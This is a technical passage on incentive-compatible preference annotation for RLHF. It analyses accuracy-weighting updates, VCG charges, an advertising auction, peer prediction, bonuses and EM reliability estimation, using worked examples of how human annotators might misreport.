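A developer who ignored the annotators and always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 in every round. For the first two years, the bound is a weaker guarantee than that. Collecting more prompts per round doesn't tighten the bound, which depends only on the number of rounds. A product with a two-hour training cycle, like Cursor's code editor, would reach 2,897 rounds in eight months.

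Actual regret can be much lower. Suppose one annotator reports 0.9 for one of the responses in each pair and is right nine times out of ten, while the other four always report 0.5. If each round has enough prompts for luck to average out, the good annotator's share of the weight rises from 20 to about 50 per cent over 52 rounds. The average regret is about 0.07 per round, compared with 0.10 if the weights had stayed equal. Reweighting helps in this case, but a year isn't long enough to shift nearly all the weight to the best annotator.

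WSU gives up some accuracy to keep annotators truthful. Freeman and colleagues note that, for squared error and honest experts, Hedge can keep total regret within a limit proportional to ln N, however many rounds there are. With η = 1/2, the limit is 2 ln N, which is 0.06 per round for five annotators over a year. Annotators would exaggerate at this setting of η, for example by reporting 0.85 for a belief of 0.8. If their beliefs are well calibrated, this adds less than 0.003 to anyone's expected squared error. A developer who cares about accuracy more than honesty for its own sake might reasonably choose Hedge and accept the exaggeration. In experiments on FiveThirtyEight forecasting data, Freeman and colleagues also found that WSU performed worse than Hedge for squared error.

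### Noisy outcomes and late arrivals

The developer may sometimes record the wrong outcome. Hao and Duan show in their 2026 paper what happens if each outcome is wrong with probability ε, independently of the reports. The annotator then does best by predicting the recorded outcome, which means reporting

(1 − 2ε) × belief + ε

With ε = 0.1, an annotator with a belief of 0.8 should report 0.74. The distortion is never larger than ε, but the regret bound rises by 2ε per round, or 0.2 here, and this per-round increase doesn't shrink with more rounds.

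The analysis assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. Outcomes from users can err consistently in one direction, as when ChatGPT users rewarded flattery in April 2025. An annotator who wanted more weight would learn to predict that users would approve of flattery, and the update would treat that annotator as accurate.

The 2026 paper also considers annotators who join late. If a newcomer is more accurate than an established annotator by a gap of Δ in expected squared error, the newcomer's expected weight catches up within about

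ln(established weight / newcomer's weight) / (α × Δ)

rounds. With α = 0.166 and Δ = 0.1, this takes 42 rounds for a newcomer with half the weight and 139 for one with a tenth.

The result assumes that newcomers start with less weight than established annotators, and the developer would have to arrange this. Weights start at 1 and fall, and even a good annotator, with an average error of 0.16, has a weight of only 0.25 after 52 rounds, so a newcomer who started at 1 would have four times as much. Annotators with poor records could then regain their influence by leaving and rejoining under another name.

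### One annotator per round

Asking every annotator about every pair is expensive. In a cheaper version, the developer picks one annotator per round, with probability proportional to their weight, and follows that person's reports.

The standard method for this setting is EXP3, a variant of Hedge. It divides the selected annotator's error by the probability of selecting them, which makes the estimated errors correct on average. The division also strengthens the incentive to exaggerate. When five annotators are equally likely to be picked, the error is multiplied by five, so a learning rate of 0.2 has the same effect as a rate of 1 under Hedge. An annotator whose belief is 0.8 would then do best to report 0.90.

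Hao and Duan replace the exponential with another straight-line update. Each annotator has a score γ, which starts at 1, and a weight of (1 − β)γ + β. The constant β keeps everyone's weight above zero, so the developer continues to sample all of them. After selecting an annotator with probability θ, the developer multiplies that person's γ by

1 − α × squared error × (1 − α/θ) / θ

The paper claims that regret is at most 2√(7NT ln N) for N annotators over T rounds. For five annotators and 52 rounds, this bound is 2.1 per round, which is more than the largest possible squared error, 1. With five annotators, the bound falls below 0.25 per round only after about 3,600 rounds.

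The proof of this claim mistakenly uses 2β/N as an upper bound for 1/N, which is valid only if β is at least 1/2. Hao and Duan require β to be at most 1/2, and their formula makes β shrink as T grows. Without that step, the proof leaves a term that grows in proportion to T, so it doesn't establish that regret per round approaches zero.

The design may also fail in very long runs. Each annotator's γ keeps falling unless they are always exactly right, while β stays the same. Once all the γs are far below β, the weights are almost equal and the developer picks annotators nearly at random. This wouldn't have appeared in the paper's simulation, because the best annotator's squared error was never above 0.01, so their γ hardly fell.

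Other methods for this setting have weaker but more secure guarantees. A version of WSU by Freeman and colleagues has regret of order T^(2/3) for experts who care only about the next round. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) proves that this version can't do better in the worst case, whatever its settings. Komiyama and colleagues reach the same order for experts who look further ahead, and believe no truthful method can improve on it.

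### Simulations and the GPT-2 experiment

Hao and Duan's 2024 simulations took prompts from a collection of Reddit posts but generated both the annotators' preferences and the correct answers at random. With five annotators, the more accurate an annotator was, the higher their final weight. With 100 annotators, regret per round fell towards zero under the weighted method but stayed level under the plain average and the median.

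The 2026 simulations used five annotators whose reports differed from the outcome by set amounts. The best annotator was always within 0.1 of the outcome, the second was off by about 0.5, and the other three were off by more. After 500 rounds, the best annotator had over 90 per cent of the weight. In the version with one annotator per round, the developer was selecting the best annotator nearly 80 per cent of the time after 2,500 rounds. This was an easy test, because none of the other four did better than someone who always answered 0.5 would have.

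Hao and Duan report that Hedge's regret per round did not fall over time in a comparison with 50 annotators. The incentive to exaggerate seems far too small to explain this. At the learning rate they give for 500 rounds, an annotator with a belief of 0.8 would report 0.808, and the exaggeration shrinks as the number of rounds grows. They don't explain how their simulated annotators misreported under Hedge.

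The 2026 paper also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify a radio channel as busy or idle. The data came from about 500,000 WiFi transmissions over four channels. Simulated users with different levels of noise and bias served as annotators and reported how likely each channel was to be busy. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training and 5,000 test examples.

Hao and Duan compared their method with five others:

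- the median
- Hedge
- expectation-maximisation (EM), which estimates reliability from agreement among annotators
- a Bayesian method that estimates each annotator's accuracy
- an online weighted-majority vote that Liu and Etesami presented at NeurIPS 2025 in *Online Mixture of Experts*

Hao and Duan's method had the highest win rate, and the median came second. The weighted vote and the Bayesian method did about as badly as Hedge and EM, which the paper describes as making GPT-2 worse. The order was the same with larger versions of GPT-2. Hao and Duan's method still beat the median with 15 and 25 annotators, though its win rate dropped slightly. The paper plots the win rates as curves and doesn't list their values.

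The win rate is the share of test questions that the trained model answers correctly and the original GPT-2 answers incorrectly. It leaves out questions that the model got wrong only after training. If the original model were right half the time, a model that always gave the opposite answer would have a win rate of 50 per cent but be no more accurate than the original.

The experiment shows that accuracy weights can improve training data when some sources are much better than others. It provides little evidence about honesty, because no person decided what to report. The regret bound doesn't explain the result, since it allows regret of 0.60 per round for five annotators over 20 rounds.

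### Preferences as forecasts

The method requires an outcome that the developer can observe. For traffic questions, the 2026 paper proposes using delayed data from nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads, and for radio channels, checking transmission records afterwards. It acknowledges this kind of verification is "unavailable in generic crowdsourcing tasks" such as those on Mechanical Turk, which are much closer to ordinary preference annotation.

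If the developer learns every outcome, it could train on the outcomes directly, without annotators. Annotators are still useful if their reports arrive much sooner, or if the developer can afford to check only some of the pairs. Checking a random sample would preserve the incentive to be honest if annotators can't tell which pairs are in it.

The 2024 paper applies the method to summaries and uses customers' experience to establish which summary was better. In the contract example, suppose an annotator would choose response A over response B only 10 per cent of the time, but knows that 73 per cent of customers prefer A. Reporting their own preference of 0.1 gives an expected squared error of 0.59, while reporting 0.73 gives an error of 0.20. The method therefore rewards annotators for accurately predicting other people's preferences and penalises them for truthfully reporting an unusual preference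 of their own.

On Coyne's evidence model, the developer wants a forecast, but on the authority model, the update gives annotators a reason to hide their views.

### What a lie costs

Hao and Duan assume that annotators want weight and don't care how it affects the policy. An annotator who wanted a particular model would compare the weight they'd lose by lying with the lie's effect on training. In the earlier example with five annotators, one person raised the policy's probability of giving A from 17 to 69 per cent by reporting 1 instead of 0.7. With α = 0.166, that lie would reduce their expected weight by only 1.5 per cent.

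Repeated lies reduce an annotator's weight further. Someone who exaggerated this much in all 52 rounds would end up with 44 per cent of the weight they would have had by answering honestly, but would have had considerable influence in the meantime. A larger α would take more weight from liars, but also from honest annotators who were unlucky. The formula for α makes it smaller as the number of rounds grows, so each lie reduces an annotator's weight by less in a longer project.

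A lie in the final round carries no penalty, because it affects only a weight that the annotator will never use. The same is true for any annotator who is about to leave, as contractors often are.

It is also unclear how a developer would turn weight into something annotators value. If pay were proportional to raw weight, everyone's pay would fall, and the good annotator with an average error of 0.16 would earn 75 per cent less after a year. If pay were proportional to each person's share of the total weight, honesty would no longer always be the best strategy under the quadratic update, so the developer would need WSU or Komiyama and colleagues' lottery instead.

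Accuracy weights may also fail to deter annotators from misreporting when they want to please an audience. Hao and Duan cite Roughgarden and Schrijvers on the wet bias in weather forecasts, which that paper attributes to the public's dislike of unexpected rain. Forecasters with this motive would change their reports only if they cared more about the weights than about the audience.

### Why the two papers disagree about the median

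The median is strategyproof for annotators with single-peaked preferences about the result, but Hao and Duan (2024) call it untruthful because they assume that annotators want the developer to use their own report. Under the median, the developer uses only the middle report. If four annotators report 0.4, a fifth who believes 0.7 has no chance of being the median by reporting honestly, but has the same chance as the others by also reporting 0.4. Hao and Duan show that all the annotators can settle on the same number in this way, even if none of them believes it.

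The 2026 paper drops this argument and cites Moulin's result that the median is truthful. Its only objection is to the median's regret. Suppose the first response is always better, one annotator always reports 1, and the other four honestly report 0.2. The median is 0.2, so its squared error is 0.64 in every round, however many times the one annotator has been right. The paper's conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods, which contradicts its analysis.

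Both papers are correct about the annotators they describe. A developer who expects annotators to care about the resulting policy has good reason to use the median. If annotators instead care about their standing with the developer, and outcomes are available, accuracy weights are more suitable.

### The best annotator and social welfare

Low regret means the developer does almost as well as the best single annotator, which can be a weak standard. Suppose one annotator always knows the answers to medical questions, another always knows the answers to legal ones, and each reports 0.5 on the other's subject. If the subjects are equally common, each annotator has an average squared error of 0.125, while a plain average of their reports has an error of 0.0625. If medical questions become more common, the update gradually shifts weight to the medical expert, and the developer loses much of what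 the legal expert knows. The developer could avoid this by keeping separate weights for each subject, but would then have fewer outcomes for updating each set.

Rewarding accuracy is also different from maximizing social welfare. The method in the 2026 paper is designed to give the most accurate annotator the largest weight and to shrink the weights of inaccurate ones toward zero. That makes sense when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a channel is busy. When annotators disagree about what they want, it can leave a minority with no influence on the result.

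Suppose that 70 per cent of customers prefer short answers and the outcomes follow their choices. An annotator who reports a firm preference for short answers has an expected squared error of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for one who reports a firm preference for long answers. After 52 rounds with α = 0.166, the second annotator's weight is about 2 per cent of the first's, even if the customers who want long answers care far more about length than the majority does. The regret bound still holds, because it depends only on how well the reports predict customers' choices.

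## Can payment make annotators honest?

Payment can make honesty the best choice, but the right scheme depends on what annotators want. Some have a stake in the model, such as company departments that will share it. They gain from exaggerating, so the developer charges them for their influence. Hired annotators mostly want to earn money without working too hard, so the developer has to make careful, truthful answers pay better than guesses. Unlike accuracy weights, most of these schemes don't require the developer to find out later which response was right.

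### Charging people for their influence

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which economists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, the developer asks each person how much each possible result would be worth to them and picks the result with the highest total. Each person then pays the amount by which everyone else would have been better off if that person had stayed away.

In an earlier example, annotator 1 wanted detail, annotator 2 wanted warmth, and annotator 1 got the dry response by pretending to dislike warmth. Suppose a reward of 1 is worth $1,000 to each of them.

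| | Both truthful | Annotator 1 pretends to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Balanced | Dry |
| Annotator 1: value − charge | $500 − $0 = $500 | $750 − $500 = $250 |
| Annotator 2: value − charge | $500 − $250 = $250 | $0 − $0 = $0 |

Without annotator 1, the policy would give the balanced response, which is worth $500 to annotator 2. If annotator 1 lies, annotator 2 loses that $500, so annotator 1 has to pay $500 and ends up worse off than by telling the truth. When both are truthful, annotator 2 pays $250, because without annotator 2, annotator 1 would have had the dry response.

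The same argument works for any number of people. A person's net benefit is

own true value + others' reported value − the most the others could have had without this person

An annotator can't change the last term through their own report. The first two terms add up to the total that the developer maximises when the annotator is truthful, so no lie can give the annotator a better result.

### Sharing the cost of one model

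Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that pay for one fine-tuned model together, such as several hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, w. The developer then chooses the policy that maximises

w₁ × v₁(π) + … + wₙ × vₙ(π) − penalty for moving away from π_ref

where vᵢ(π) is the average reward that a member of group i gets from the policy. The penalty can be the KL divergence or one of several related measures. Rewards can't be negative, and each group's rewards are scaled, for example so that its favourite response is worth 1.

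Without charges, honesty is almost never a group's best choice. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain by understating the reward of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report, if that reward is above zero and the group isn't indifferent between all responses. For groups whose lowest reward is already zero, a second theorem shows that honesty is still not the best choice under a mathematical condition that the paper argues is very likely to hold.

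Suppose two groups have one member each, the reference policy gives A and B equally often, and β = 0.5. Group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.4. Group 2 values A at 0.2 and B at 1.

| | Group 1 truthful | Group 1 claims B is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gives A | 40% | 60% |
| Value to group 1 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| Charge to group 1 | 0.076 | 0.234 |
| Net benefit to group 1 | 0.565 | 0.525 |

The lie raises the value of the model to group 1 by 0.118 but raises its charge by 0.158.

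The charge in the table is a generalised VCG payment, because the ordinary formula leaves out the penalty. Sun and colleagues treat the penalty as a loss to one more participant. They prove that every group then does best by reporting both its rewards and its size truthfully, whatever the others do. Charges are never negative, and a truthful group never pays more than the model is worth to it.

The developer has little freedom to choose a cheaper or simpler charge. With a KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty best for everyone can differ from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report, such as a flat fee. The method also requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't work for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes only the reward of the worst-off group.

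In practice, the developer measures rewards with some error. If the error in each reward is at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting. With an error of 0.05, that is 0.1 per member, on a scale where a member's favourite response is worth 1. The theorem uses the largest error, not the average, so the limit is low only if the error is small for every response. Reward models tend to be least accurate on unusual responses.

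The charges are also expensive to calculate. To find out what the others would have had without a group, the developer has to train the model again without it, so ten groups mean ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- Compare the final policy only with versions saved during the main training run. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects which versions exist, so the guarantee of honesty is no longer strict.
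- Train without each group but stop early. This keeps honesty optimal, but some charges may come out negative, which means the developer pays the group.

The paper's experiments used Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. In one task, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In the other, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. The researchers trained a model for each goal, blended the two models in various proportions, and used the training rule to choose among the blends. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate its differences with the other group. Both tactics led to a model that the group valued more, but in every setting the charge cancelled the gain.

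The experiments show that simple lies can change the result with real language models, which was not obvious from the theory. They provide less evidence that the charges make annotators honest. A rule that can find the exact best blend in a short list meets the conditions of the proof, so the proof already guaranteed that honesty would come out ahead.

### An auction over replies

VCG payments can fail when the developer finds only a good policy instead of the best one, because a lie might then steer the search towards a result that the liar prefers. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid this problem with an auction called MOSAIC, which doesn't change the model at all. Their participants are advertisers who want a chatbot to mention their products. For each question from a user, the auction works as follows:

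1. A language model writes several candidate replies.
2. Each advertiser reports how much each reply is worth to it.
3. The platform draws one reply at random. A reply is more likely to win if advertisers value it highly or if the chatbot would have been likely to write it anyway.
4. The platform charges each advertiser according to how far its report shifted the odds.

Suppose there are two candidate replies, each with a 50 per cent chance of being chosen if a certain advertiser takes no part. One mentions the advertiser's product and is worth 1 to the advertiser, and the other is worth nothing. With τ = 1 (τ plays the role of β), reporting these values truthfully raises the first reply's chance to 73 per cent. The expected charge is 0.11, so the net benefit is 0.62. If the advertiser claims that the mention is worth 2, the chance rises to 88 per cent, but the charge rises to 0.33 and the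 net benefit falls to 0.55.

Honesty is optimal for advertisers however many candidate replies there are, and the result approaches the ideal policy as the number grows. In 1,250 simulated auctions with two advertisers each, results with 20 candidates were close to the estimated ideal when the model that wrote the candidates had descriptions of the advertisers. An advertiser that dislikes some of the replies can still lose by taking part, and Soumalias and colleagues explain that no auction that makes honesty optimal and approaches the ideal policy can rule this out. Users don't bid, and the auction protects their interests only by staying close to what the chatbot would have written for them.

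### Payments based on comparisons

Both of these schemes require numerical rewards from participants, but annotators usually give comparisons. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) designs a VCG-style payment for annotators whose preferences differ. The paper proves that truthful feedback is each annotator's best strategy and that the resulting aggregation rule maximises social welfare. If choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, combining annotators' rewards leads to the same mechanism as combining their preferences.

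Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, calculate the payments from the comparisons. In their setting, an electricity grid operator pays households to change when they use power, and the households find it easier to compare two schedules than to put a price on either. The operator estimates each household's costs from its comparisons, then uses the estimates to choose schedules and payments.

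After K comparisons per household, the most one household can gain by lying is of order d/√K, where d is the number of features that determine its costs, so asking four times as many questions halves the incentive to lie. In a simulation with 1,000 questions per household, a household that overstated its costs gained up to 0.22 when the operator paid what it claimed, but no more than 0.03 under VCG. The method can estimate costs in money only because the paper assumes that the randomness in people's answers is known. Without that assumption, a household that answers very consistently would look like one with very high costs.

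Landolt and colleagues also prove a result for repeated rounds. Over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average gain per round approaches zero, and halving it takes eight times as many rounds. The proof requires costs to stay the same in every round. It also requires the operator to choose the questions, and the pay for answering them, without looking at earlier answers, so households can't lie to get easier questions later. But in iterative preference learning, the answers shape the policy that writes the next responses, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

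### Hired annotators and effort

Most hired annotators have little interest in influencing the model, so charging them for influence is pointless. Manyika and colleagues propose three properties for a scheme that instead pays annotators for effort and truthfulness. Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, as its name implies, requires that answering without reading not be an equilibrium, so if every annotator did it, at least one would gain by starting to read. ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility is a version of the usual requirement that an annotator does best by reporting truthfully when the others do. Effort Competitiveness concerns the reward for effort, presumably so that working hard pays at least as well as the alternatives.

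They also outline a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three properties. The proposal is still a research programme, but its list of properties is a useful standard for judging the schemes that do have proofs.

### Paying for agreement

Without an answer key, a developer can compare annotators with one another. Peer prediction schemes pay annotators according to how their reports relate to other people's. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) describes the simplest version, output agreement, which pays 1 if two people give the same answer and 0 if they don't.

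Output agreement fails for two reasons. First, annotators can earn full pay without reading anything if they all choose the first response every time. Second, it penalises annotators who honestly report unusual preferences. In the contract example, where 73 per cent of people favour A, an annotator who favours B has a 27 per cent chance of being paid for an honest report and a 73 per cent chance for a false one.

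Later schemes therefore pay only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. The developer rewards two annotators for giving the same answer to the same question and subtracts the rate at which their answers to unrelated questions match. The answers of annotators who always choose the first response match equally often in both cases, so these annotators earn nothing.

Those schemes assume that the questions are statistically alike and independent, but comparisons are connected. If A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this connection to set the pay. Suppose the policy has written responses A, B and C. Annotator 1 compares A with B, annotator 2 compares C with B, and annotator 3 compares C with A. The table shows annotator 1's pay in points.

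| Annotator 2 prefers | Annotator 3 prefers | Pay for reporting A | Pay for reporting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | +2 | −2 |
| C | C | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | C | −2 | +2 |

If an annotator really prefers A to B, then A is probably strong and B is probably weak. Others are therefore likely to prefer A to a third response, C, and to prefer C to B. For example, suppose that the three true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, in an order that nobody knows in advance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who prefers A to B should expect others to make each of these choices with probability 0.58. An honest report then earns 0.33 points on average, and a false one loses 0.33.

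Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is each annotator's best reply when the others are honest. No equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more than honesty, and the only other one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer. Payments are the same in both, but a few questions with obvious answers would show whether annotators are reversing their answers.

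### When annotators agree without reading

Guessing is still an equilibrium. If the other two annotators answer at random, annotator 1 earns zero on average whatever they report, so they have no reason to read carefully. All three would be better off if they all read carefully, provided the pay covers the effort, but no annotator can bring that about alone. The scheme makes the guessing equilibrium unattractive but doesn't remove it, so it falls short of the first property on Manyika and colleagues' list.

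Annotators who all rely on the same easy clue, such as length, are a more serious problem. Suppose all three choose the longer response. If A is longer than B, annotator 1 earns 2 points when the length of C is between those of A and B, and 0 otherwise. When every order of lengths is equally likely, the average is 0.67 points, twice what honest annotators earn. The points in effect reward answers that fit a single consistent ranking, and answers based on length fit one perfectly, unlike honest opinions. Annotators who all ask the same language model would gain in the same way.

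This doesn't contradict the theorem, which considers only annotators whose reports depend on the preference they formed, not on other features of the responses. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a newer scheme and acknowledge the same limitation. They ask each annotator to rank several responses and pay for every pair that a randomly chosen peer ranks the same way. They prove that honesty pays best only if annotators can't coordinate on some external ordering of the responses.

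Within that limit, ranking has an advantage for cautious annotators. If the others are honest, an honest report gives an annotator both higher average pay and a better chance of reaching any given level of pay. The scheme also allows some annotators to be more reliable than others. It works because people start with no reason to favour any particular response, so an annotator who has formed an honest opinion about a pair should expect a peer to agree more often than not. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the chance of agreement is 67 per cent.

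Annotators who know their tastes are unusual don't meet this condition, and they can gain in either scheme by hiding what they think. Chen, Feng and Yu consider their assumption reasonable for judging the quality of a language model's output but not for polarised subjects such as politics. Their main test used existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. When they calculated payments from the real rankings, over 75 per cent of people earned a positive amount, compared with about half when everyone's answers were random. They had restricted this group by sex, age and region to reduce differences in taste, though they report that the scheme also worked in wider groups. The people who ranked the sushi were not answering for these payments, so the test shows that the payments track real preferences but not how annotators would react to them.

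The scheme also has to pay enough to cover effort. Suppose reading two responses carefully takes 50 cents' worth of effort. Honest work earns 0.33 points more than guessing, so each point must be worth at least $1.53. Payments go as low as −2 points, so annotators could lose $3.06 on a single comparison. Chen, Feng and Yu say that adding 1 point to every payment would prevent losses, but it would take 2. Each comparison then costs the developer about $3.56, seven times the value of the effort. Paying annotators based on their total points over many comparisons would be cheaper, because few honest annotators would end up with a negative total.

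### Test questions and bonuses

A more familiar method is to mix in test questions with known answers and pay a bonus for getting them right. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies which kind of bonus works best. In their model, an annotator reads a share of the comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The company can't see this share and has to estimate it from a sample of checked answers.

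Suppose a batch contains ten test questions. A careful reader gets 95 per cent of them right and a guesser gets 50 per cent. Reading the whole batch costs $30 in effort, and reading part of it costs proportionally less. The table shows an annotator's expected bonus minus the cost of effort.

| Share read carefully | $35 for at least 8 right | $7 for each right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.91 | $35.00 |
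| 80 per cent | $5.59 | $36.20 |
| All | $4.60 | $36.50 |

An annotator offered an all-or-nothing bonus does better by guessing a fifth of the answers, because they'll probably pass anyway. Paying for each right answer makes it worth reading everything. The per-answer bonus is larger in total, but the developer can reduce the basic fee by $35 without changing the incentives.

Liu and colleagues prove a general result that supports the same conclusion. They measure the gap between the company's payoff and what it could achieve if it observed quality directly. With n checked answers, the gap is of order 1/n for payments that rise steadily with measured quality, and of order 1/√(n log n) for all-or-nothing bonuses. No contract improves on the 1/n rate. Earlier research favoured all-or-nothing bonuses, but it assumed that annotators choose between a few fixed levels of effort.

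Unlike peer prediction, test questions give annotators a reason to read even if no other annotator does. But they measure attention rather than honesty, because a strategic annotator can answer the obvious questions correctly and misreport on the close ones, where reports matter most. On matters of taste, tests would also teach annotators to copy the developer. Liu and colleagues suggest instead checking whether each annotator's answers are consistent, although strategic annotators can pass such checks too.

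### Outside motives and collusion

Peer prediction and bonuses both assume that annotators care only about pay and effort. At the rate calculated above, an annotator loses an average of $1 by giving a false report instead of an honest one. An organisation that wanted a tenth of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 to be misreported would therefore have to pay the annotators about $140,000 to cover their losses. That would deter an individual with a grudge, but perhaps not a company whose product depends on the result.

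VCG charges make honesty the best strategy for annotators who have a stake in the model, but only when they act alone. Suppose two people each value response A at $100, and a third values B at $500. If all three are truthful, the policy gives B. If the first two each claim that A is worth $600, the policy gives A, and neither pays anything, because A would have won without either of them. One person with two accounts could do the same.

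Developers can make collusion harder by verifying identities and limiting what people can claim. Sun and colleagues' scaled rewards and maximum group size limit claims in this way, although they introduced the scaling to match common practice in training. Such limits reduce the damage from collusion without removing the motive for it. For peer prediction, the developer can pair annotators at random and hide their peers' identities. That prevents private deals but not a shared habit such as choosing the longer response.

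### Bills, budgets and unequal wealth

People who annotate for a living, or who rate a chatbot's answers for free, won't agree to pay a charge. A developer can instead pay everyone a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. In the example with detail and warmth, each annotator could receive $300, and annotator 2 would keep $50 after the charge. The fee must not depend on the annotator's own report, so the developer can't refund each person's charge. Somebody also has to cover the difference between the fees and the charges, which is $350 here. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that VCG payments generally don't balance the planner's budget.

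Participants may also be unable to afford their charges. A truthful person never pays more than the result is worth to them, but a small clinic can value a model at $10,000 without having $10,000 to spend. A cap on charges would help the clinic but weaken the guarantee. If the developer had capped charges at $100 in the earlier example, annotator 1 would have kept $650 by lying but only $500 by telling the truth.

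Unequal wealth is also a problem, because VCG measures welfare by willingness to pay. A hospital that would pay $10,000 for a more formal model outweighs 19 clinics that would each pay $500 for a friendlier one, even if the clinics need it more. Scaling everyone's rewards to the same maximum gives each member equal influence, but the developer must still convert rewards into dollars at a single rate. Suppose the rate is $1,000 per unit of reward, and group 1 from the fine-tuning example is rich enough to value a unit at $3,000. Its net benefit is then about $1,850 if it is truthful and $2,040 if it lies. When wealth differs, the developer therefore can't both give members equal influence and set charges that match what each group would really pay.

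These objections are weakest inside one organisation, where departments already have budgets and pay for shared services, and a manager can adjust any budget that is unfairly small. Selling influence over the behaviour of a model that serves the general public would be hard to defend even if every bidder were honest.

### Charges over several rounds

Sun and colleagues' charge is paid once, for one model. A developer who trains in rounds could apply it in each round, but honesty might then stop being the best choice. In the fine-tuning example, suppose both groups value the policy from each round equally and the developer resets the reference policy after round 1. Group 1 either tells the truth throughout or lies in round 1 only.

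| | Truthful in both rounds | Lies in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gives A, round 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Net benefit to group 1, round 1 | 0.565 | 0.525 |
| Policy gives A, round 2 | 31% | 50% |
| Net benefit to group 1, round 2 | 0.522 | 0.615 |
| Total | 1.087 | 1.140 |

Lying lowers group 1's payoff by 0.040 in the first round but raises it by 0.093 in the second, because training then starts from a policy that favours A. The second-round charge takes that starting point as given, so group 1 never pays for having moved it. To restore the incentive to answer truthfully, the developer would have to charge group 1 for the loss its lie causes others in all later rounds, which requires predicting how training would have gone without the lie.

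A simpler option is to keep the original reference policy and use only new reports in each round. An early lie then has no effect on later policies in this example, and honesty is again best in every round. However, the developer loses the benefits of pooling old and new data. New responses must also come from a source that earlier reports don't influence, which rules out the usual practice of sampling them from the latest policy.

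Peer prediction's guarantees also assume that annotators reason correctly about probabilities and about one another, but people paid every week are more likely to repeat whatever paid well last time. Feng, Yu and Chen study annotators who learn this way in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. Without colluding, such annotators could discover that choosing the longer response pays twice as much as reading the responses.

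## Can training withstand dishonest labels it does not prevent?

Training can withstand dishonest labels when they are rare and scattered, but it works poorly when they are common or are all biased in the same direction. A developer can estimate which annotators are reliable, discount labels that look wrong, or trace the labels that did harm, all without changing annotators' incentives or needing a theory of what they want. But the developer has to judge each label by how well it agrees with the others, which makes honest labels that reflect unusual preferences look wrong too.

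### Reliability estimated from agreement

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating people's error rates without knowing the right answers. In its simplest version, every question has one correct answer that nobody observes, and each annotator reports it with a fixed probability, their reliability. Expectation-maximisation (EM) finds the answers and the reliabilities together by repeating two steps:

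1. In the E-step, take the current reliabilities as given and calculate how probable each answer is.
2. In the M-step, take those probabilities as given and set each annotator's reliability to the average probability that their reports were right.

Suppose five annotators choose between a short (S) and a long (L) response to each of four prompts. The developer initially assumes that every annotator has a reliability of 0.70 and that both responses are equally likely to be better.

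| | Reports on prompts 1 to 4 | Start | After one pass | After two passes | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | S, S, S, S | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Annotator 2 | S, S, S, L | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 3 | S, S, L, S | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 4 | S, L, S, S | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 5 | L, L, L, L | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

In the first E-step, each extra vote for the short response multiplies its odds by 0.7/0.3. The annotators split four to one on prompt 1, so the short response is better with probability 0.93. They split three to two on the other prompts, which gives 0.70. In the M-step, annotator 2's reliability becomes the average of 0.93, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30, or 0.66. With further passes, the probability that the short response is better approaches 1 on every prompt.

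The model treats an annotator with a reliability below 0.5 as usually wrong and counts their reports as evidence for the opposite choice. Annotator 5's reports for long responses therefore become evidence for short ones. That makes sense for a person who misread the instructions and pressed the wrong button every time. But if annotator 5 simply likes long responses, the method counts their honest reports as evidence against the responses they prefer.

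### Copying the majority

Annotator 5 could have avoided this by reporting the short response every time, which would have raised their reliability after the first pass from 0.24 to 0.94. Hao and Duan prove in an appendix to their 2026 paper that EM can reward copying. Their M-step also includes a prior on each annotator's reliability. With a starting reliability of 0.70 and a prior worth one right and one wrong answer, an annotator who joins four others in choosing A ends up at 0.66, and one who dissents ends up at 0.36. An annotator can therefore earn a higher reliability by guessing what the others will report, without judging which response is better.

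Under the model, one annotator with a reliability of 0.95 outweighs three with 0.70. A strategic annotator could therefore build up trust by agreeing with everybody on the obvious pairs, then misreport on the few they care about.

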